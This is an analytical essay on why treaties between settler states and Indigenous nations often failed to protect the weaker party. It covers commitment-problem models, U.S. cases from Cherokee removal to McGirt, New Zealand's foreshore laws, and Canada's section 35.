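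In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), Spirling examined whether the 1871 reform affected the terms tribes received. Before the reform, the president negotiated agreements and the Senate approved them. Afterwards the House of Representatives, whose members answered to different voters, also had a say. Spirling found little sign that this changed the terms. They had already become harsher in the 1820s, which he attributed to the growing economic and military power of the United States relative to the tribes.

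Spirling's evidence supports a narrower claim than his conclusion that specific institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power. The reform changed only which American politicians approved the deals. It gave no tribe a vote, a veto or a court, so the study cannot show whether any of those would have helped. The data also end in 1911, sixty years before tribes began to regain authority from a United States that was by then much more powerful.

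Wording is also an imperfect guide to harshness. An early treaty may use the word "peace" often because the parties had just fought a war. "Reservation" appears at the harsh end of the scale, but a nation about to lose everything might have bargained hard to get one. Readers also can't tell from the text whether anyone kept the bargain. In 1851 more than 100 California nations signed 18 treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify them, and the nations lost the land without compensation. Spirling's data include rejected treaties like these, so the scale can measure only what negotiators offered, even when the nations never received it.

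Copying between treaties can also distort the count. *Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground* (Catalano 2018) traced repeated passages through nearly 400 treaties and found that drafters often borrowed from earlier ones, usually recent treaties with nearby nations. If one harsh treaty became the model for ten others, the software would count eleven harsh treaties, although the drafters had chosen the wording only once.

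Land prices are a useful check because they do not depend on phrasing. In *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis supervised by Anderson, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. On the central and northern Great Plains it paid an average of about ten cents an acre, when the usual minimum price for public land had been $1.25 since 1820. The terms almost certainly got worse over the century, but the claim that the turn came in the 1820s is less secure because it depends more heavily on Spirling's scale.

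### How the nations lost their leverage

The 1820s are a plausible date for the shift from negotiating to taking, because by then the eastern nations had lost their European allies. Around the Great Lakes, the French, the British and the Indigenous nations had accommodated one another for generations, since none of them could get its way by force. France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763. During the peace talks that ended the War of 1812, British diplomats asked for a permanent Indian territory south of the Great Lakes, then dropped the demand. Spain agreed to give up Florida in 1819. After that, an eastern nation that broke off talks with the United States had no other power to turn to.

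Settlers changed the balance of power in several ways. The non-Indigenous population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Many of these people could not afford to buy land legally. In 1820 the smallest plot on sale was 80 acres, which at $1.25 an acre cost $100 in cash, about 100 days' pay for a farm worker in Massachusetts. So they squatted, sometimes on public land that had not yet been surveyed and sometimes on land that still belonged to an Indigenous nation.

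The U.S. government effectively enforced its ban on private purchases of land from Indigenous nations, which kept out rival buyers, but it failed to keep out squatters. Squatting was illegal, and in 1807 Congress authorized the army to remove squatters, but the army rarely did. After troops cleared part of the Ohio Valley in 1785, some settlers came back even though soldiers had destroyed their improvements three times. Andrew Jackson suggested seizing squatters' livestock, and the War Department refused. A land official in St. Louis reported that fewer than five militiamen in the territory would march against them.

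Squatters also drew the government into their disputes, because it usually defended them when a nation drove them out by force, even if they had started the trouble. Kades suggests that it could not have persuaded people to buy land on the frontier otherwise. The government sometimes paid a murdered Indian's family a set sum, typically $100 or $200, to keep a revenge killing from turning into a war. From 1830 Congress gave squatters on public land a temporary right to buy it at the minimum price without competition, and in 1841 it made that right permanent.

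Sometimes the government used settlement as a weapon. The Seminoles had fought removal from Florida for years when an 1842 law offered 160 acres there to any man able to bear arms who would live on the land and improve it for five years. Within two years settlers had taken 1,048 permits, covering most of the 200,000 acres on offer. Kades draws on the economist Douglas Allen's argument that homesteading was a cheap substitute for soldiers.

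Settlers also brought disease, which killed far more Indigenous people than war did. They cleared forests and drove away game. A hunting ground without game was worth less to the nation that owned it, so the nation might accept a lower price. Kades sees this as one reason the government preferred compact settlement.

Railways extended the pressure to places that few settlers had reached. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1862 promised the builders land along a route that crossed territory the nations had not ceded. Carlos and colleagues point out that Congress knew this, because the act required the government to extinguish Indian title along the route "as rapidly as may be". When the line was finished in 1869, part of it in Nevada still ran across unceded land. The railway gave its builders and their customers a financial interest in land they did not yet own, and could carry settlers and troops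 there.

### Settlement nearby and the Michigan exception

Carlos and colleagues tested the effect of settlement using data on 1,855 present-day counties where an Indigenous nation first ceded land between 1790 and 1871. Their figures for every second decade are below.

| Decade | Cumulative share of counties with a first cession | Average settlers per square mile at the start | Average in the most densely settled neighboring county |
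|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1810 | 34% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1830 | 65% | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 1850 | 76% | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| 1870–71 | 100% | 21.2 | 35.5 |

The last row reaches 100 percent only because the sample leaves out places without a cession in this period. Settlement and cessions also both increased over time, so the averages are weak evidence. The more useful test compares counties that had similar numbers of settlers but different numbers in neighboring counties, and estimates how likely a county was to be ceded in a given decade. Even a few settlers in a neighboring county made a cession more likely.

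When a city grows toward a farm, the farmer usually gets richer, because the land is worth more and nobody can take it without paying. Nearby settlers could have strengthened the nations' bargaining position in the same way if the nations had been able to refuse to sell, but judging by the data, most could not.

Michigan was an exception. From 1838 federal officials pressed its Indigenous communities to move west. They answered, "We do not wish to go West: we object to it entirely." Only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. In 1850 about 6,000 still lived in the state, on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with savings from their treaty payments.

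These communities could not have defeated the US Army any more than the Cherokees could. Carlos and colleagues think the difference was probably that settlers wanted Michigan's land less than land in Georgia, where the Cherokees had productive farms and prospectors had found gold. This explanation also fits events within Michigan, where soldiers in 1840 rounded up many of the Potawatomi in the south of the state, which had better farmland. Buying land may also have helped, because it gave communities a title that American courts recognized.

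The raid-or-trade model can explain the exception. Suppose a state has a 95% chance of winning a valley by force, and fighting would cost it 5. If the valley is worth 100 to the state, fighting brings a net gain of 90 on average. If the valley is worth only 5, the expected winnings are 4.75, slightly less than the cost, so the state does better to leave the owners alone.

The settlement data cannot separate demand from military power, because each settler both wanted land and could serve in the militia. Settlers may also have moved toward places where they expected a cession, which would make their numbers partly a result of the nations' weakness. Comparing particular cases helps more. The army had similar superiority in Michigan and Georgia, but demand for land differed. In Ohio, demand stayed high while the military position changed. In 1793, American commissioners offered the northern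 nations a large payment for land there, but the nations, which had recently won two major battles, refused. An American army beat them at Fallen Timbers in 1794, and the nearby British garrison shut its gates to them. The following year they ceded most of what is now Ohio.

Each comparison involves only a few cases, but together they suggest that both factors mattered. Low demand was a less reliable protection than strength, because a mineral discovery or a new railway could raise demand within months. Senator John Weller of California used this argument in 1852 to defend the rejection of his state's 18 treaties. Some of the proposed reservations contained minerals, and he told the Senate that once digging there became profitable, the whole US Army could not keep the miners out.

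## Why promises to the weaker party fail

Senator Weller's argument against the California treaties suited his voters, but it pointed to a real difficulty. A nation that gives up land in return for a promise has to rely on the other side to keep it for years afterwards, when that side will usually be stronger and have less reason to do so.

A commitment problem arises when a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep a bargain. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used it to explain how two states can fight a war that leaves both worse off than a deal would have. In his account, this can happen even if neither side lies and both agree about who is stronger.

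### An example with two periods

Suppose a nation and a settler state are bargaining over a valley that yields 100 today and 100 tomorrow. Today they are evenly matched. The winner of a war would hold the valley in both periods, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. Fighting today is therefore worth 80 to each side (half of 200, less 20).

By tomorrow the settler state will have grown. It would then win a war 95 times in 100, and its losses from the fighting would be only 5, so in the raid-or-trade model the nation could keep at most 10. Today the settler state can offer at most 60, because its citizens already live on the rest of the land and it will not move them. Peace would therefore bring the nation at most 70 over the two periods. The nation fights because war would bring it 80.

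| | Nation today | Nation tomorrow | Nation's total | Settler state's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War today | | | 80 | 80 |
| Peace, and the settler state reopens the terms tomorrow | 60 | 10 | 70 | 130 |
| Peace, and the settler state keeps a promise of 45 per period | 45 | 45 | 90 | 110 |

Both sides would do better if the nation got 45 in each period than if they went to war, and today the settler state would sincerely promise this. But tomorrow the state will be able to take 90 for itself instead of 55, and the nation knows this. The nation could solve the problem by threatening to fight tomorrow rather than accept 10 if the state believed the threat, but by then fighting would be worse for the nation than giving in.

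The limit of 60 matters only because the example is so short. If the settler state could hand over the whole 100 today, the nation would end up with 110 and would keep the peace. Over ten periods, handing over the whole 100 in the first period would not be enough to keep the peace. Fighting at the start would be worth 480 to the nation, while peace would bring it at most 150, with 100 in the first period and up to 50 in total over the other nine.

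Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let B be the value of everything the two sides have to divide from now on. Let M₁ be what the rising side could secure by fighting, and M₂ what the declining side could secure. If future gains count as much as present ones, bargaining fails when

M₁(tomorrow) − M₁(today) > B − [M₁(today) + M₂(today)]

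The left side is the rising party's gain in strength from one period to the next. The right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. In the ten-period example, the settler state's position improves by 370, while peace saves only 40. Powell finds the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and ordinary domestic politics. He lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons parties cannot commit themselves.

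### Why most nations signed instead of fighting

Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. On this reasoning, Indigenous nations should have fought early, while they were strong. Some did, but many more signed treaties.

One reason these promises fail is that many weaker parties could not foresee the shift in power. In 1780 a leader on the upper Missouri could not have known how fast the settler population would grow. American officials had a better idea. Henry Knox, Washington's secretary of war, expected in 1789 that Indians would soon vanish from the country east of the Mississippi. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, a chapter of the legal history *Becoming Nations Again*, points out that a government with this belief could promise annual payments forever without expecting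 to pay for long.

Even a nation that foresaw the settlers' growing strength could not have stopped it by threatening war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by Debs and Monteiro that a rival can deter a military build-up that it can see happening. But the settlers' strength grew mostly through births, immigration and the diseases that killed Indigenous people, and no government could have stopped these to avoid a war.

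Losing land in small steps also made it harder to choose a moment to fight. Land is a source of power, so each cession leaves a nation less able to refuse the next. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which the stronger side always demands as much as it can without making war the better choice for the weaker side. If each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the weaker side never fights and can still lose a great deal.

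Some nations saw the danger. In 1786 an alliance that included the Haudenosaunee, the Shawnee and the Cherokees told Congress that treaties should need the consent of all the alliance's members. In 1793 the northern nations refused the American payment for Ohio land and suggested giving the money to the settlers there, so that the settlers could afford to leave. This was shrewd because settlers were often the first to break a treaty.

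### When a government does not restrain its own people

After defeating France in North America, Britain issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763. It reserved the land west of the Appalachians for Indigenous nations, forbade colonists to settle there and allowed only the Crown to buy it. The next year, chiefs from 24 nations met British officials at Niagara and agreed that only governments should buy and sell land.

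Britain intended the Proclamation line to be temporary. Many colonists had expected to settle beyond it, and some regarded it as theft. George Washington privately saw it as a temporary way to keep the nations quiet, and in 1767 he asked a surveyor to find him good land on the far side. In 1768 British officials moved the line west by buying a huge area from the Haudenosaunee, although the Shawnee and others hunted there. The Proclamation lasted better in Canada, where, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *Treaties*, it established the treaty process that the Crown later used on the prairies.

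The United States had the same trouble with settlers. The Creeks, who could raise more than 5,000 fighters, made a treaty with Washington's government in 1790 that guaranteed their remaining territory and barred Americans from entering it without a passport. Settlers went in anyway. Georgia did nothing to keep them out, and the troops Knox sent made little difference. The Creeks were strong enough to get good terms in the treaty, but they depended on the federal government to police its own citizens, which it could not do.

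### Cherokee removal

The United States promised in treaties to protect the Cherokees' boundaries. But in 1802 it promised Georgia to buy out Indian land claims inside the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. These promises conflicted if the Cherokees refused to sell. The Cherokees, unlike Georgia's white men, could not vote in federal elections.

In 1827 the Cherokees adopted a written constitution and declared themselves a nation that no one could remove without its consent. Georgia's legislature responded by annexing their land, arranging to distribute it to white citizens, and declaring the Cherokee government, courts and laws abolished. After prospectors found gold on the land, the legislature forbade the Cherokees to dig for it.

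Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, supported Georgia. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by only five votes in the House. The act let the president negotiate land exchanges but gave him no power to force anyone out. Later that year, at Georgia's request, Jackson withdrew the federal troops who had been keeping gold diggers off Cherokee land. A more sympathetic president might not have saved the Cherokees. In 1827 John Quincy Adams had threatened to use force against Georgia to protect the Creeks, but backed down when the governor prepared the militia to resist.

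The Cherokees hired William Wirt, a former US attorney general, to argue *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* before the Supreme Court. Georgia sent no one to argue its side, but it won in 1831 because the Court held that the Cherokees were not a foreign state. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *The Cherokee Nation Cases (1831-1832)* notes, however, that Chief Justice Marshall suggested the Court might decide the question of territorial rights in a "proper case with proper parties".

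Georgia soon provided such a case. Its legislature required white people living in Cherokee country to get a state license and swear to support Georgia's laws. One target was Samuel Worcester, a missionary advising Cherokee leaders on their legal rights. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* describes how the state arrested him three times. A Georgia judge freed him after the first arrest because he was also a federal postmaster, so the governor persuaded the federal government to dismiss him. The Georgia Guard arrested him again in July 1831. His daughter died while he was out on bond and living in Tennessee, and the guard arrested him a third time when he came home to comfort his wife.

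That September a Georgia court sentenced Worcester and ten others to four years of hard labor. Nine accepted pardons, but Worcester and Elizur Butler, a missionary and doctor, refused. Lawyers paid by the Cherokee Nation took their case to the Supreme Court, which ruled for them five to one in March 1832. Marshall wrote that the Cherokees were a distinct community with their own territory, in which "the laws of Georgia can have no force".

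### What the Court ordered in *Worcester*

The Court did not order President Jackson to protect the Cherokees, though many people believe that it did and that he refused, saying, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it." The law professor Steve Vladeck (2025), in *Bonus 129*, points out that neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party to the case, which concerned the validity of a Georgia criminal law. The justices addressed their order in Butler's case to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, reversing his conviction and dismissing the charge (DocsTeach, *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution*).

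Vladeck considers the famous quotation almost certainly apocryphal. It first appeared in print in 1864, more than thirty years later. Jackson did write to his friend John Coffee in April 1832 that the decision "has fell still born" and that the Court could not make Georgia obey.

Georgia defied the Court by keeping both men in prison. The justices had finished their term and could do nothing more until January 1833. The law professor Gerard Magliocca concludes that Jackson "had no legal duty to act". *History Is Being Distorted to Insinuate Trump Will 'Defy' Courts*, by the conservative columnist Jarrett Stepman, quotes this view in Jackson's defense. Magliocca is probably right about the judgment, but Stepman's defense leaves out the treaties. The United States had promised to protect Cherokee territory, and a statute of 1802 allowed the president to use troops against intruders on Indian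 land. Jackson could have kept that promise without a court order, but he chose not to.

Late in 1832, South Carolina declared that federal tariffs had no force within its borders, and Jackson supported a "Force Bill" to strengthen federal enforcement. Insisting on South Carolina's obedience would have been awkward while Georgia ignored the Supreme Court. The Conversation's *Trump wasn't the first president to confront the Supreme Court* recounts how Jackson's allies persuaded Georgia's governor to pardon the missionaries. Georgia repealed the law it had used against them, and they left prison in January 1833. Their release ended the case, but the Federal Judicial Center notes that Georgia went on seizing Cherokee land and giving it away.

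Some Cherokees concluded that the nation could no longer stay in the East. In December 1835 a small group of them signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all Cherokee land there for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The principal chief, John Ross, and most of the nation opposed the treaty, and the Cherokee government had not authorized it. The US Senate approved it by a single vote.

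The treaty gave the Cherokees two years to leave, and most stayed. In 1838, the year after Jackson left office, about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen took families from their homes and held them in camps. Some 16,000 Cherokees went west in all, many on foot. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 died in the camps or on the way.

To keep the promise to the Cherokees, a president would have had to use force against American voters on behalf of people who could not vote. Being able to sue Georgia in their own name would have helped the Cherokees, because pardoning two missionaries would not then have ended the matter. But Jackson also needed a reason to act on a ruling. South Carolina gave him a reason to act when it threatened the tariff, the federal government's main source of income. Georgia's seizure of Cherokee land took nothing from the federal government that Jackson wanted to keep, even if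 removal left the country as a whole worse off.

### When the legislature overrides the treaty

Jackson's government at least wanted a signed treaty before it moved the Cherokees, but in 1871 Congress banned new treaties with Indigenous nations. It did so partly because the House of Representatives objected to funding treaties it had no part in making. *Reservations and Federal Power*, a later chapter of *Becoming Nations Again*, suggests that this was perhaps the largest reason.

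Supporters of the ban also spoke openly about the shift in power. Representative Aaron Sargent of California said that treaties might have made sense eighty or a hundred years earlier, when great confederated nations stood on the country's borders, but that the tribes were no longer its equals. Ely Parker, the commissioner of Indian affairs and himself a Seneca, argued that a treaty requires two sovereigns, each with "sufficient authority and force to compel a compliance with the obligations incurred". This comes close to Fearon's point that a promise needs something to enforce it. But Parker concluded that the government should stop making treaties, though he could have asked for a better way to enforce them. American Indian magazine cautions that he may only have been following the official line.

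Senator Eugene Casserly, also of California, warned that the ban would be "the first step in a great scheme of spoliation". The ban left existing treaties in force, but *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* showed in 1903 that they gave little protection against Congress.

The Kiowa and Comanche accepted a reservation in what is now Oklahoma under an 1867 treaty. The treaty had an unusually strong safeguard, which made any later sale of reservation land invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for an agreement to divide the reservation into individual plots and open the rest to settlers. Many signers said the interpreters had misled them, and the Interior Department itself counted too few signatures. Congress changed the terms and enacted them in 1900 without returning to the tribes for approval. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the secretary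 of the interior, Ethan Hitchcock.

The Supreme Court ruled against him without deciding whether enough men had signed or whether anyone had deceived them. It held that neither point mattered, because plenary power allowed Congress to break the treaty. It also said that courts must presume Congress had acted in good faith. While the case was under way, the government had opened more than two million acres to settlers.

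Under US law, Congress can also override a treaty with France or Japan by passing a later statute. But a foreign government can respond with tariffs or by moving closer to a rival, so Congress has some reason to hesitate. The Kiowa could do nothing comparable in 1903. Their treaty had a good rule about consent, but Congress could decide for itself whether to follow it.

The promise might have held if an ordinary majority in Congress had been unable to repeal the three-quarters rule and the courts had been willing to enforce it. A weaker remedy is to make Congress pay for what it takes, as the Supreme Court did in 1980 over the Black Hills. Compensation makes breaking a promise more expensive, but it does not return the land.

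### When courts redefine the right

Judges can also narrow a right that no legislature has repealed, by deciding that it was smaller than the weaker party had thought. In 1789 Knox wrote that Indians, as the first occupants, possessed "the right of the Soil", and that no one could take it from them without their free consent or a just war. In 1823 the Supreme Court described a lesser right in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*.

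The case was a dispute between non-Indians over land in Illinois, and no Indigenous nation took part. The Johnson family based its claim on private purchases from Indigenous nations in the 1770s, while William M'Intosh had bought from the federal government. Historians have since established that the two sides' tracts did not overlap, and some suspect that the two sides cooperated to get a ruling.

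Marshall, writing for a unanimous Court, ruled for M'Intosh. He relied on the doctrine of discovery, under which the first European nation to reach a territory acquired title to it. The people living there kept a "right of occupancy", which they could give up only to that nation or its successor. Marshall seems to have had doubts about this. He called the claim "extravagant", but wrote that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny".

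Under the decision, the nations could stay on their land and use it as they liked, and anyone who bought land from them held it subject to their laws. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* argues that, given the politics of the time, Marshall could easily have erased their rights. But these rights fell short of ownership, and later judges narrowed them further.

The Tee-Hit-Tons, a Tlingit clan of about 65 people in southeastern Alaska, claimed more than 350,000 acres that their ancestors had long used. In 1951 the federal government sold timber from the area to a private company. The clan sought payment under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. In 1955 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the clan had no property to be paid for. It held that Indian title amounted to permission to stay on the land if Congress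 had never formally recognized it, and that Congress could end that permission without paying.

Justice Stanley Reed justified this with a general history of the tribes, in which they had lost their land to "the conquerors' will" and had not really sold it. That history fits the Tlingit badly, since the United States bought its claim to Alaska from Russia and fought no war of conquest against them. Reed also mentioned the government's warning that similar claims already pending came to $9 billion with interest. That sum may have influenced the justices more than the history did.

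*Oliphant v. Suquamish Indian Tribe* (1978) narrowed tribes' power to govern. In 1973, Suquamish police arrested Mark Oliphant, a non-Indian living on the tribe's reservation near Seattle, for assaulting an officer. No statute had taken away the tribe's power to try non-Indians, but the Supreme Court ruled six to two that tribes had lost that power when they came under the protection of the United States and could regain it only from Congress.

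Justice William Rehnquist accepted that the wording of the tribe's 1855 treaty would probably not have been enough to remove its power to prosecute non-Indians. He relied heavily on the assumption that tribes lacked this power, which he believed Congress, the executive and the lower courts had long shared. About 50 members and almost 3,000 non-Indians then lived on the reservation, so the decision left the tribe without criminal authority over nearly everyone there. In 2013 Congress let tribes prosecute non-Indians for domestic violence, and in 2022 it added other crimes, including some assaults on tribal officers.

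More precise promises would have helped in some of these cases. The Tee-Hit-Tons would have had a good claim to compensation if Congress had formally recognized their title, and judges would have found it much harder to deny the Suquamish authority over outsiders if a treaty clause had granted it. But no drafter can anticipate every question, so it also matters who interprets the text. In all three cases the judges belonged to the stronger party, and a ruling for the tribes would have unsettled land titles, cost the government money or put non-Indian citizens before tribal courts.

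The direct remedy would be a court that the stronger party does not control. In 1926 one such court, an arbitration tribunal set up by Britain and the United States, awarded the Cayugas living in Canada $100,000 for treaty payments they had stopped receiving. The tribunal heard their claim only because the British government took it up.

### When a new statute cancels a court victory

Judges sometimes enlarge a right, but the gain may not last if the legislature can reverse it. In New Zealand, the Treaty of Waitangi guaranteed Māori the undisturbed possession of their lands and fisheries. In the 1990s, tribes at the top of the South Island struggled to get permission for marine farms in the Marlborough Sounds. They asked the Māori Land Court to declare that the foreshore and seabed there were customary Māori land, and the government replied that the Crown owned them.

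In June 2003 New Zealand's Court of Appeal held, in *Ngāti Apa v Attorney-General*, that the Māori Land Court could hear the tribes' claim to the seabed, because Māori customary rights last until Parliament clearly removes them. The court did not rule that the tribes owned it. Within days the Labour government announced it would legislate. Ministers argued that the country needed certainty about who owned the coast, and many New Zealanders feared losing access to the beaches.

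In May 2004 at least 15,000 people marched on Parliament in protest, but the government passed the Foreshore and Seabed Act that November. The act gave the Crown ownership of the foreshore and seabed and stopped the claims the court had just allowed. It left alone the thousands of pieces of foreshore already privately owned, so it is hard to explain the act as simply a defense of public access.

Unlike the Kiowa in 1903, Māori could respond by voting, and New Zealand reserves some seats in Parliament for voters on a separate Māori roll. Tariana Turia, a Labour minister, resigned over the legislation and helped found the Māori Party. After the 2008 election, the National Party governed with the Māori Party's support and agreed to review the act.

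Parliament replaced it in 2011 with the Marine and Coastal Area (Takutai Moana) Act, under which nobody owns most of the foreshore and seabed. A Māori group can obtain "customary marine title" to an area if it holds the area according to tikanga, or Māori custom, and has used and occupied it exclusively since 1840 without substantial interruption. Holders cannot sell the area or close the beach to the public, but they can refuse permission for many new developments.

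The value of the 2011 act depended on how strictly judges read the word "exclusively", since other people had fished and sailed in most of these waters for generations. In 2023 the Court of Appeal read it generously. A new coalition led by the National Party promised to overrule that reading by statute. In December 2024 the Supreme Court replaced the Court of Appeal's reading with a stricter one, but the government considered even that too lenient. In October 2025 Parliament passed an amendment that made the act's test harder to meet. The amendment also set aside rulings made after July 25, 2024, so groups that had won those cases had to argue their claims again.

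New Zealand's Parliament can repeal almost any law by a simple majority, and no court can strike down its laws. Customary rights would be safer if a simple majority could not change them. Without that protection, they depend on whether a governing party needs Māori support in Parliament. The National Party wanted that support in 2008, but in 2023 it formed a majority with two other parties, one of which had made the amendment a condition of joining the government.

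## Legal protections that held

The Kiowa lost in 1903 although their treaty clearly required their consent. Five years later the same Court gave two tribes in Montana a prior claim to a river's water, based on an agreement that did not mention water. Since then, courts in several settler states have enforced old or vague texts against governments that wanted to ignore them.

### Water at Fort Belknap

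In 1888 the Gros Ventre and Assiniboine accepted the Fort Belknap Reservation in northern Montana, a small remnant of a territory they had shared with other tribes. The Milk River formed the reservation's northern boundary. Farmers upstream took so much water that in the dry spring of 1905 almost none reached the reservation, and the federal government sued them on the tribes' behalf. The farmers had a reasonable defense, since the agreement set aside land for the tribes but did not mention water, and the farmers had followed state law.

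The Supreme Court ruled for the tribes, eight to one, in *Winters v. United States* (1908). The government had wanted the tribes to farm, but the land could not be farmed without irrigation. Before 1888 the tribes had controlled both the land and the water. Justice Joseph McKenna asked, "Did they give up all this?", and the Court decided they had not.

*Winters* relied on two rules of interpretation: a tribe keeps whatever it did not clearly give up, and judges read unclear passages as the tribe would have understood them, because the United States drafted the text in its own language. Courts later added that they would not treat a treaty right as repealed unless Congress had made its intention plain. Congress can meet that requirement in one sentence, but it has to act openly, and the right survives if it does nothing.

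The decision was valuable because western states ration water by seniority. In a dry year, the holder of the oldest right gets a full share before holders of newer rights get any, and a farmer who stops using water can lose the right to it. A reservation's right dates from the reservation's creation or earlier, and the tribe keeps it even if the water goes unused. In 1963 the Supreme Court awarded five reservations on the lower Colorado River about 900,000 acre-feet a year, enough to cover 900,000 acres a foot deep.

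Tribes have had much more trouble getting water than winning the legal right to it. For most of the century the federal government built dams and canals for other farmers but few for tribes. In 2024 Fort Belknap was still waiting for Congress to approve a settlement that would pay for the works it needed. The Navajo Nation asked the courts to make the government plan for the tribe's water needs, but in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the Navajo treaty of 1868 imposed no such duty.

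### Half the salmon

In 1854 and 1855, tribes around Puget Sound signed treaties giving up most of what is now western Washington. They kept the right to fish "at all usual and accustomed grounds and stations", in common with the territory's citizens. Washington State later treated this as permission to fish under the same rules as everyone else, and it arrested tribal members who fished off their reservations without following those rules. By the early 1970s, tribal fishers caught roughly 5 percent or less of the salmon. Some tribal members fished openly to provoke arrest. Billy Frank Jr., a Nisqually fisherman, went to jail about 50 times.

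The federal government sued the state in 1970, and 14 tribes eventually took part. Judge George Boldt, a conservative appointed by President Eisenhower, heard the case for three years. American negotiators had explained the treaties in Chinook Jargon, a trade language of a few hundred words, so he doubted that the tribes could have agreed to fine legal distinctions. He also looked up "in common" in dictionaries from the period. In February 1974 he ruled that the phrase meant sharing equally. The tribes could take up to half of the harvestable fish passing their traditional fishing places, after enough had escaped to spawn.

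Many non-Indian fishers ignored the ruling, and protesters hanged Boldt in effigy. Washington's supreme court held that state officials had no power to enforce the tribes' share. Boldt therefore began regulating the fishery himself, and federal officers patrolled the water. A federal appeals court compared the resistance to the defiance of school desegregation.

The US Supreme Court largely upheld the Boldt decision in 1979. It capped the tribes' share at half the catch, allowed courts to lower that share if a tribe needed less for a moderate living, and confirmed that federal judges could keep running the fishery if the state would not comply. In 1984 Washington's voters passed an initiative against special fishing rights for Indians, but it had no effect because a state cannot repeal a federal treaty. Congress could have repealed the treaty rights but did not.

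The tribes and the state now manage the salmon together. In 2018 an evenly divided Supreme Court left in place an order requiring Washington to replace hundreds of road culverts that blocked fish, at a cost of billions of dollars. But half of a shrinking salmon run can be a small catch, and the tribes have no comparable control over the dams and cities that damaged the rivers.

### Eastern Oklahoma after *McGirt*

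Oklahoma prosecuted tribal citizens in the east of the state for more than a century on the assumption that the reservations there no longer existed. Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen serving a long sentence for sexual crimes against a child, argued that the state had no authority to try him. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) the Supreme Court agreed, five to four. Congress had divided the Muscogee (Creek) reservation into private plots and restricted the tribe's government, but no statute had ended the reservation. Justice Gorsuch wrote that unlawful acts do not change the law, however long and vigorously they are carried out.

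The Muscogee (Creek) reservation, which the Supreme Court recognized in McGirt v. Oklahoma, includes most of Tulsa. Oklahoma courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw and Seminole reservations, and together the five cover more than 40 percent of the state. The ruling concerned jurisdiction, not ownership, so nobody lost a house. Federal prosecutors and tribal courts took over thousands of cases against Native defendants, including a new federal case against McGirt that ended in another prison sentence.

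Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court to overrule *McGirt*. The Court declined, but in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) it narrowed the ruling's effect. Victor Castro-Huerta, a non-Indian, had neglected his Cherokee stepdaughter. Most lawyers had assumed that only the federal government could prosecute a non-Indian for a crime against an Indian on a reservation. The Court held, again five to four, that the state could too. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg after *McGirt*, cast the deciding vote.

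State courts have since limited that gain. In December 2024 Oklahoma's highest criminal court let Tulsa prosecute an Osage citizen, who was not a member of the Muscogee Nation, for drunk driving on the Muscogee reservation. In July 2025 the state's supreme court allowed Oklahoma to tax the income of a Muscogee citizen who lived and worked on the reservation, reasoning that *McGirt* dealt only with criminal law. Tulsa, however, agreed in June 2025 to leave criminal cases against Native defendants on that reservation to the Muscogee Nation, despite the governor's objections.

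In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978, seven to two. Before the act, state agencies and private adoption services had removed perhaps a quarter to a third of all Native children from their families. The act gives tribes a role in custody cases and directs state courts to prefer relatives, then other Native homes. Texas and several adoptive couples argued that Congress had no power to pass it. The Court disagreed, partly because Congress's power over Indian affairs is so broad. The same doctrine had defeated the Kiowa, but here it protected Native families because Congress had legislated in their favor. The justices did not decide whether the preferences discriminate by race, because they held that the challengers could not raise that question in this case.

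### Canada's section 35

The American rulings all leave Congress free to change the result. Canada went further in 1982, when it took control of its constitution from Britain and added Section 35, which recognizes and affirms "the existing aboriginal and treaty rights of the aboriginal peoples of Canada". The prime minister and provincial premiers had dropped the clause during bargaining in November 1981, then restored it with the word "existing" added after protests in Canada and lobbying in London.

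Entrenchment means protecting a right from repeal by an ordinary majority in the legislature. Changing section 35 requires the consent of the federal Parliament and at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half the provinces' population. Canadian legislatures can override some other constitutional rights for five years at a time, but they cannot use that power to override section 35.

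The section does not list the rights it protects, so judges had to work out what it meant. The first major case began when the government charged Ronald Sparrow, a Musqueam fisherman, with using a net longer than his license allowed. In *R. v. Sparrow* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada set out a test consisting of the following questions, taken in order.

1. Did the right still exist in 1982? If the government says it had already ended the right, it has to show a clear and plain intention to do so.
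2. Does the law interfere with the right? The person claiming the right has to show this.
3. Does the government have a strong enough reason, such as conserving fish?
4. Has it acted honorably? Judges ask whether it interfered as little as possible, consulted the people affected, paid for anything it took and gave their needs proper priority.

The test protects a right but allows governments to limit it. Musqueam fishing for food comes after conservation but ahead of commercial and sport fishing. In 1997 the Court accepted mining, forestry, hydroelectric power and even the settlement of newcomers as possible reasons for limiting Aboriginal title. A government still has to defend its reasons before a judge, which the US Congress did not have to do in *Lone Wolf*.

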